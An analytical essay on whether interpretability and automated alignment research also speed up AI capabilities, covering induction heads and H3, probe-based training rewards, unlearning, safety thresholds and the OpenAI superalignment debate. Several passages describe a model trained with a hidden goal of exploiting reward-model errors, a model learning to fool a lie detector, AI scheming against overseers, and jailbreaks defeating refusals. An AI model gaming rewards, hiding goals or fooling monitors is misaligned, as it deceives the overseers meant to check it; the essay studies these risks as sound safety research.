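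Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, hoped that reverse-engineering models would help with the models' safety problems. They studied 34 transformers during training and disabled individual attention heads more than 50,000 times to measure the effect. Induction heads appeared at the same point in training as a sharp improvement in "in-context learning", the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Disabling these heads greatly reduced this ability in small models, but the evidence that they account for most of it in large models was only correlational.

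A group led from Stanford used this work to design a competitor to attention. Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. A state space model instead updates a running summary as it reads:

*x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the new token, *x*ᵢ is the summary, and training sets the matrices **A** and **B**. This method takes much less computation for long texts, but models that used it were worse at predicting language.

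In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason by giving small models two artificial tests. In the induction test, a special marker appears in a sequence and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed it the first time. In the recall test, the model reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and then has to say which number went with "a". Guessing scores 5% on the induction test and 25% on the recall test.

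| Design | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity on real text | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| GSS (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 (new design) | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | already uses attention |

Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

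Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs could not recall what came just after a particular token or compare tokens in different places. Their new layer, H3, can do both. One state space model holds the last few tokens, shifting each by one place when a new token arrives, and another stores information for the rest of the text. Multiplying their outputs lets a stored item through only when the tokens match.

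H3 closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point perplexity gap between GSS and the transformer. This is the clearest case for the argument from understanding, because safety researchers described a mechanism and other people used the description to find and fix a weakness in a different design.

However, the measured contribution is much smaller in the best version of H3, which includes two ordinary attention layers. Adding the same layers to the older GSS design brought its perplexity down to 19.8, against 19.6 for H3, and trying that did not require knowing what an induction head is. The tests were also only a rough guide to performance on real language, since S4D beat GSS on both but predicted text worse. H3's speed came from the state space approach, which was not new, and from a separate algorithm for running it efficiently on existing chips.

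A reply under *Interpretability externalities case study*, a post about whether H3 shows that interpretability can do harm, pointed out that no advance of this kind had yet contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Mamba, a 2023 design by Albert Gu and H3's co-author Tri Dao, builds on H3 and uses its own induction test. Large models such as AI21's Jamba (2024) and Nvidia's Nemotron-H (2025) combine Mamba layers with attention, so the reply is less reassuring than it was. It is unclear how much later these designs would have appeared without the research on induction heads.

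Studies of attention have improved existing designs too. Transformers often direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a text, known as "attention sinks", even when those tokens mean little. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that models with limited memory for text broke down once they dropped the first tokens, but kept working for millions of tokens if they stored them alongside the most recent text. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits research on attention sinks and unusually large attention values with "numerous fundamental improvements". He adds that such studies can be informal and rely partly on intuition, unlike the structured analysis that dominates interpretability. So the understanding that has helped capabilities most may not be the kind that alignment researchers usually pursue.

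### Using interpretability to train models

Developers have recently begun to use interpretability during training, which would make the link to capabilities much more direct. The best-measured example comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google.

The researchers first used a stronger model with web search to label the claims in Gemma's answers as true or false. They then trained probes on Gemma's internal states to find claims and estimate whether each was false. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes scored Gemma's response, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely. Checking a claim with a probe cost about a ninetieth as much as checking it with the stronger model.

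The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. For every 100 false claims the original model made, training alone removed 10, inserting corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing prevented another 35, and the corrections themselves fixed 13 more. Without the probes, the trained model would make only 10 fewer. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

A customer would call this a better product, but Chen and colleagues counted false claims among the alignment failures their agents tried to fix. The probes helped the model use information it already had, and there is no sign that they made it better at reasoning or coding. They also required little understanding of the model, because a probe can detect that a claim is doubtful without showing how the model came to make it.

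Several other papers from 2026 use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many features that ideally each stand for a recognisable concept. *Less is Enough* looks for features that matter for a task but are missing from the training data, and generates examples to fill the gaps. *From Insight to Action* uses features to select from existing data, and *Teach the Way It Thinks* uses them to guide the choice of data. *Qwen-Scope* uses them both to generate data for safety training and to stop a model from unexpectedly switching languages.

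These methods could become important for capabilities, but they have to beat choosing training data at random. *From Insight to Action* cites studies in which data selection methods often did almost no better than random selection on large datasets. A gain on a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory would use the method to train its largest models.

Developers can also build interpretability into a model from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, which can trace its output to human-understandable concepts and to training data. They report that it is competitive with open models that took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. This is a developer's claim about its own product, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of interpretability because the models differ in other ways,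 including their data. At most, the result suggests that making a model easier to understand need not make it less capable.

Using interpretability in training may also damage it as a safety tool. A model rewarded for satisfying a lie detector could learn to fool it instead of becoming honest. Prasad and colleagues guard against this by running the reward probes on the original model's internal states, which training doesn't change. In the publication post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda says he wants people to test such methods, partly to find out whether they break interpretability techniques or just make failures harder to see.

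### Discoveries that mostly help safety

In a 2025 study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave a model the hidden goal of exploiting errors in the scoring models used for RLHF. For example, the model put chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that the scoring models overrated such answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to expose strange behaviour.

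The discovery that this model had learned to please faulty scoring models helps a lot in judging whether to trust it, but hardly at all in making it better at mathematics or programming. The method behind such a discovery may still help with both safety and capability. Sparse autoencoders helped to expose this model's goal, and other researchers use them to choose training data.

One commenter under the H3 post attributed the difference to how researchers choose their targets. Anthropic's researchers studied how transformers function in general, so their work produced many findings, and most easy uses of such findings are for capabilities. The commenter preferred research on a model's values, such as activation additions, which change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen list of numbers to its internal state. If *v* is the difference between the model's internal states for "love" and "hate",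 adding a multiple of *v* while the model writes tends to make its text more loving. This technique can show which values a model's internal states represent, and there is little sign so far that it makes models more capable.

Another participant objected that targeted research is good at solving known problems but can miss the unexpected ones that broad research can reveal. That is a serious drawback if a model might have goals that its developers never imagined. The audit of the hidden goal shows that the two kinds of research can work together, since general tools answered a narrow question about one model.

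The same participant also questioned the argument that a shared discovery must help capabilities more because capabilities are easier to improve. If capabilities researchers already have 20 promising ways to make a model better, a 21st may add little. But alignment researchers with no workable approach might gain a lot from their first one.

### Knowing the flaw without having the remedy

Even knowing why a model performs poorly may not lead to a better model. Researchers have long known that language models are bad at spelling partly because they receive text as tokens rather than letters. They could feed in single letters, but an English token averages about four letters, so the sequence would be four times as long and the attention calculation about 16 times as large. A remedy that needs less computation was harder to find than the explanation.

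Finding where a model represents a concept doesn't guarantee control over it either. Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes a plan to predict what a model will learn from each piece of data and then change what it learns. Goodfire warns that one obvious method, blocking training changes in the direction that represents an unwanted concept, eventually fails if the data require the concept, because the model learns another way to express it.

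Meanwhile, developers have made enormous progress without understanding their models in detail. According to the post on publishing interpretability research, most advances came from high-level insights and trial and error, and very few depended on interpreting a particular network. Kaplan and colleagues could predict how error falls as models grow without knowing what any part of a model does. A reply in the H3 discussion cites the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using more computation tend to beat designs that build in human insight. It lists a few exceptions that lasted, including attention and skip connections, which let information bypass layers.

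The historical record may not be a good test of the argument. Nanda thinks interpretability has had little effect on either alignment or capabilities, mostly because people are still bad at it. Lucius, another contributor to the publication post, thinks proper alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without any training, that was roughly as good as GPT-2. He expects that level of understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability gains, because people found today's designs largely by guesswork and the best possible designs are probably much better.

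Lucius may be right about complete understanding, but alignment might not require it. To stop a model from deceiving people, researchers might only need to know how it represents the difference between what it believes and what it says, not how it proves theorems. The argument from understanding is much weaker if alignment requires only a partial account of how a model works.

### Should researchers publish what they learn?

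The publication post recommends "differential publishing", in which researchers first share work with high potential to advance capabilities with a few trusted people and publish the rest widely. Its contributors disagree about how much caution this requires.

Richard Ngo would publish almost all interpretability research and ranks the danger far down his list of worries. Nanda wants a large, thriving field that includes academics who are excited about capabilities, and thinks secrecy would get in the way. He would rather people chose better projects, because research that is harmful to publish was probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper makes a similar point about risky work, and adds that many techniques for making models interpretable also make them perform worse, which would be a reason to publish them. Nate Soares would ideally create a large community whose members share results freely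 with each other, keep them from everyone else and promise not to use them for capabilities.

A commenter who admired Anthropic's research on transformers thought publishing it had probably done harm. Nanda replied that good published work draws other researchers into the field, which could be hugely valuable. The commenter answered that published work also inspires people who design new architectures, and preferred workshops for invited researchers.

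A researcher's record of harmless publications is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless, because a few results may account for most of the harm. If one result in 50 is dangerous to publish, five publications in a row will all be harmless about 90% of the time.

Secrecy also keeps a finding from researchers outside the lab but not from those inside it. The paper on induction heads came from Anthropic, and its authors included Jared Kaplan, who had led the research on scaling laws, and Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. If Anthropic had kept it private, the researchers who designed H3 would not have seen it, but people who build some of the world's most capable models would still have known about it.

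## Would an AI able to do alignment research also be able to do capabilities research?

A laboratory can keep a discovery secret, but secrecy does nothing to limit an AI system that can make more discoveries of the same kind. If a laboratory built an automated alignment researcher, it might be able to put the same system to work on capabilities the next day. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

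1. Alignment research includes designing, coding, running and interpreting experiments on AI models.
2. These activities are most of what capabilities research needs.
3. So an AI system that can do alignment research can do most of capabilities research.

The conclusion is weaker than the full dual-use claim that such a system would have every skill capabilities research needs. But a system with most of those skills would still matter, because it could make capabilities researchers several times as productive.

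### The objection to OpenAI's plan

Critics raised this objection as soon as OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger thezvi wrote that a human-level alignment researcher would also be a human-level capabilities researcher, because alignment requires too much general skill and knowledge to be a narrow, safe specialism. The post also questioned the goal of a human-level researcher, arguing that an AI below that level would be of little use and that OpenAI might be unable to align one above it.

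*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critique of an earlier version of the plan, discusses a hypothetical assistant that OpenAI trains to help its alignment team with interpretability, and whether the rest of the company could and would use it to build AGI faster. The critic thought it "highly unlikely" that anyone could build an assistant useful for alignment research but not for AI research in general. Alignment requires understanding human values, advanced engineering and dealing with an adversary, so an AI that could help with all three would be close to AGI.

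Leike had already replied to the objection in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He expected machine learning researchers to automate their own work as soon as they could, whatever alignment researchers did. To thezvi, this was a reason for pessimism. Leike's forecast has held up, since the laboratories now use AI throughout their research. This supports his view that an alignment project would add little to the danger, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

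He also argued that if the same AI can do both kinds of research, a company can easily move it from capabilities to alignment, and every company wants its own AI to be aligned. But a company bears only part of the harm it might cause, which weakens this reply. For example, a company would profit from skipping a safety study if doing so earned it $10 billion and caused an expected $100 billion of damage, of which it would bear $1 billion. Leike's suggestion that researchers concentrate on automating tasks that mainly help alignment has a similar weakness, because nothing prevents later users from applying the system to other tasks.

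Leike's remaining reply was that AI progress depends more on computing power than on research. The computing power used in AI had doubled about every 3.4 months, while efficiency took 16 months to double, by which time computing power had grown 26-fold. However, if automation made efficiency research ten times faster, efficiency would double every 1.6 months and grow about 1,000-fold over the same 16 months. Experiments also need computing power, so such a speed-up may not be achievable. Leike gave this reply little weight, because the trend might not last and someone might discover a much better design than the transformer.

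In his interview with Filan, Leike divided his plan into making a system smart enough and getting it to do alignment research that people could trust. He wasn't working on the first part, because plenty of other people were. So his plan relied on a general system that people would use for alignment research, and never required an AI that was good only at alignment.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on separating the abilities either. In an appendix on whether automating safety work would speed up capabilities, he points out that people can wait until AI is able to do the work and then make sure plenty of its work goes to safety. He also thinks so much money already goes into capabilities that safety researchers can add only a little to capabilities progress. The second argument is reasonable for a few dozen people writing papers, but it is less reassuring for a company with thousands of copies of an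 automated researcher, because what the company has them work on could determine much of its progress.

### Alignment research without experiments

The first premise is true of alignment research as a whole but not of every part of it. An AI could improve the theory of debate without training a model. Carlsmith's alignment MVP must also be able to do experiments, but a looser definition would cover an AI that only proves theorems and leaves the experiments to people.

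However, the AI systems that prove theorems today are general models. GPT-6 Astra, which solved several of the Erdős conjectures, also writes ordinary software. Even if theory requires only a narrow skill, a laboratory that wanted a harmless AI limited to theory would have to build one on purpose.

An AI that can do empirical alignment research can probably also do empirical capabilities research. For example, a laboratory could take the setup that Chen and colleagues gave their agents, replace the honesty benchmarks with mathematics benchmarks, and leave most of the rest unchanged. The agents would then be doing capabilities research, though they might not produce an important advance.

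### Skills that only large-scale training needs

The second premise is weakest for training the most capable models. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Engineers had to find faulty parts, restart the work from saved copies and keep thousands of chips from waiting for one another. Chen and colleagues' agents trained small models for about half an hour at a time, which gave them no practice at this. An AI that is excellent at such experiments could still be very bad at running a training run like Meta's.

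An automated alignment researcher that can't run large clusters lacks a real capabilities research skill, but a laboratory wouldn't need it to have that skill. Many human capabilities researchers don't run large clusters either. They test ideas on small models and pass the successful ones to specialist engineers. The AI could do the same, and its ideas would still make the next large model more capable.

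Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments. Suppose a laboratory has a million chip-hours a month, and an alignment experiment takes 100 of them while a capabilities experiment takes 10,000. The laboratory could run 10,000 alignment experiments or 100 capabilities experiments. If AI made research labour almost free, computing power would limit capabilities research long before it limited alignment research. An AI able to do both could therefore speed up alignment more.

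Carlsmith warns that this advantage may not last. If ordinary pretraining turns out to produce AI that schemes against its overseers, alignment researchers will have to try other ways of pretraining. Their experiments could then become very expensive, and the researchers would need the skills of frontier engineers.

### Would a good capabilities researcher be good at alignment?

It is less certain that an AI able to do capabilities research could also do alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike writes that automated audits can measure how well aligned a company's released models are, and that automated attacks can measure progress on AI control. For some other topics, he suggests writing detailed marking criteria and refining them until they are hard to game. Where these methods work, an AI that is good at capabilities research should do well, because someone has turned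 the alignment problem into the kind of problem it already solves. Its ability is in doubt where nobody can write good criteria, or where the AI has to decide what the criteria should reward.

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay suspects that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment. People can ultimately judge a gain in capability by the revenue AI earns, or even by the world's production of chips and electricity, but they have to judge alignment with their own fallible opinions. A reader of *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* agreed that alignment is probably harder to automate, but was unconvinced by the post's more hopeful possibility that AI might be uniquely good at discovering new paradigms. The best evidence the reader could think of for this was someone's account of using language models to explore many more creative directions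 than before.

So the ability to do alignment research seems to be stronger evidence of the ability to do capabilities research than the reverse, and which ability arrives first could matter a great deal. Suppose that building superintelligence and learning to align it would each take people ten years, and that AI makes research ten times faster. If both kinds of research speed up at once, both finish after a year. If alignment research speeds up six months later, superintelligence still arrives after a year, but by then people and AI have done only five and a half years' worth of the alignment work. Even in the first case, governments would have one year to prepare instead of ten.

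### Can a laboratory separate the two abilities?

A lab could try to build an AI that does alignment research but can't, or won't, do capabilities research. Carlsmith distinguishes "can't" from "won't" by counting an AI as capable of a task if it would do the task well with a different prompt or after a little extra training.

| Method | What it removes | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Train only on a narrow range of tasks | the ability, if training starts from scratch | substantial further training |
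| Filter knowledge out of the training data | much of the ability | further training, or documents that supply the knowledge |
| Make a trained model unlearn something | often only access to the ability | a little further training |
| Train the model to refuse | only its use | a jailbreak or further training |
| Restrict access or computing power | only its use | a decision by the owner, or theft of the model |

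Narrow training can produce an AI like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can but is no use for other research. A frontier model, however, first learns from a large part of the internet, and later narrow training adds to what it knows without reliably removing anything. In another appendix, Carlsmith accepts that alignment research is riskier than narrower sciences because it would make AI think about dangerous subjects such as human psychology, game theory and computer security. But keeping an AI ignorant of these subjects would mean departing from the standard way of training models. Since frontier models will have been exposed to them anyway, he thinks the extra risk of using those models for alignment is worth taking.

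Leike proposes splitting alignment research into small tasks. He told Filan that an automated alignment researcher wouldn't need to be efficient, because it doesn't have to compete with commercial products. Splitting the work this way would limit the system's goals more than its skills. The system would still have to write training code and interpret results, and people could assemble the same small tasks into a capabilities project.

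Removing knowledge works best before training. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted relearning it during up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, and the filtering did not visibly harm their other abilities. The models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt.

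Removing knowledge after training is much less reliable. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested unlearning methods by retraining models on some of the facts the methods had suppressed, then asking about the others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. In 2025, Bruce Lee and colleagues got more lasting results by applying unlearning to a model, then training a partly scrambled copy to imitate it. In their tests, the copy resisted retraining about as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, and took 60–80% as much compute.

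These experiments involved facts and narrow skills that a model can do without. A system that studies how training produces deception has to know how training works, so a laboratory can't remove that knowledge without making the system unfit for alignment research. The laboratory could perhaps remove knowledge of how to run large clusters, which most alignment experiments don't need. But if O'Brien and colleagues' result applies here too, the system could get that knowledge back by reading a manual.

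A model would have to recognise capabilities research in order to refuse it. This would be hard, because researchers disagree about what counts as capabilities research, and code for filtering out lies can be almost identical to code for selecting good mathematics. A user could also misstate the purpose of an experiment. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported finding jailbreaks that worked on a wide range of harmful requests in every system it had tested, although they had become harder to find. The company that trained the model can also remove its refusals.

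Restricted access has already hindered safety research. Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5, which were broad enough to stop outsiders from using it to improve AI, also prevented Kirgis and colleagues from testing it on their open-ended research questions. One of those questions was about safety, so they could not find out how well the model could help with alignment.

Limits on computing power are more selective, because they can prevent an AI from training a powerful successor by itself while still allowing alignment experiments. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. An AI with an allowance of 1,000 chip-hours a day would need about 84 years to use that much, but it could run many small alignment experiments every day. However, it could also run many small experiments on training efficiency, and the company could apply the results to its next large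 model.

### Alignment tests as warnings about capabilities

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike still describes the goal as a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people can trust to do it. Reaching this goal would be good news for alignment, but if the argument above is roughly right, the model could probably do capabilities research too.

The strength of the warning depends on the test. Proving a theorem about debate is little evidence that an AI can train better models. An AI that raises several safety scores by inventing training methods can probably raise other scores the same way. An AI that chooses a good question, runs the experiments for weeks and knows when to abandon an approach has most of what a capabilities researcher needs, except experience with very large systems. Failure is much less informative, because an AI that does badly on conceptual alignment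 problems could still be excellent at capabilities research. A laboratory therefore shouldn't treat a low score as a sign of safety.

The large laboratories have published safety frameworks in which they set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise extra precautions once a model reaches them. In 2025, three laboratories' frameworks had thresholds for AI research, but none had a threshold specifically for alignment research.

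| Laboratory | One of its 2025 thresholds for AI research | Would skill at alignment research count? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company who works remotely | probably, since some of its researchers work on alignment |
| OpenAI | helping every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | partly, but the help has to reach researchers in general |
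| Google DeepMind | fully automating the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at a similar cost | not by itself |

Anthropic's filing of November 2026 describes a different threshold, at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of capabilities progress. An automated alignment researcher wouldn't reach this threshold while it worked only on alignment, even if it could double that pace once reassigned to capabilities work. Anthropic partly allowed for this kind of problem by basing its judgement on the models it expects. A test of empirical alignment research could give an earlier and more direct warning, because a laboratory can run the test before using the model to speed up anything.
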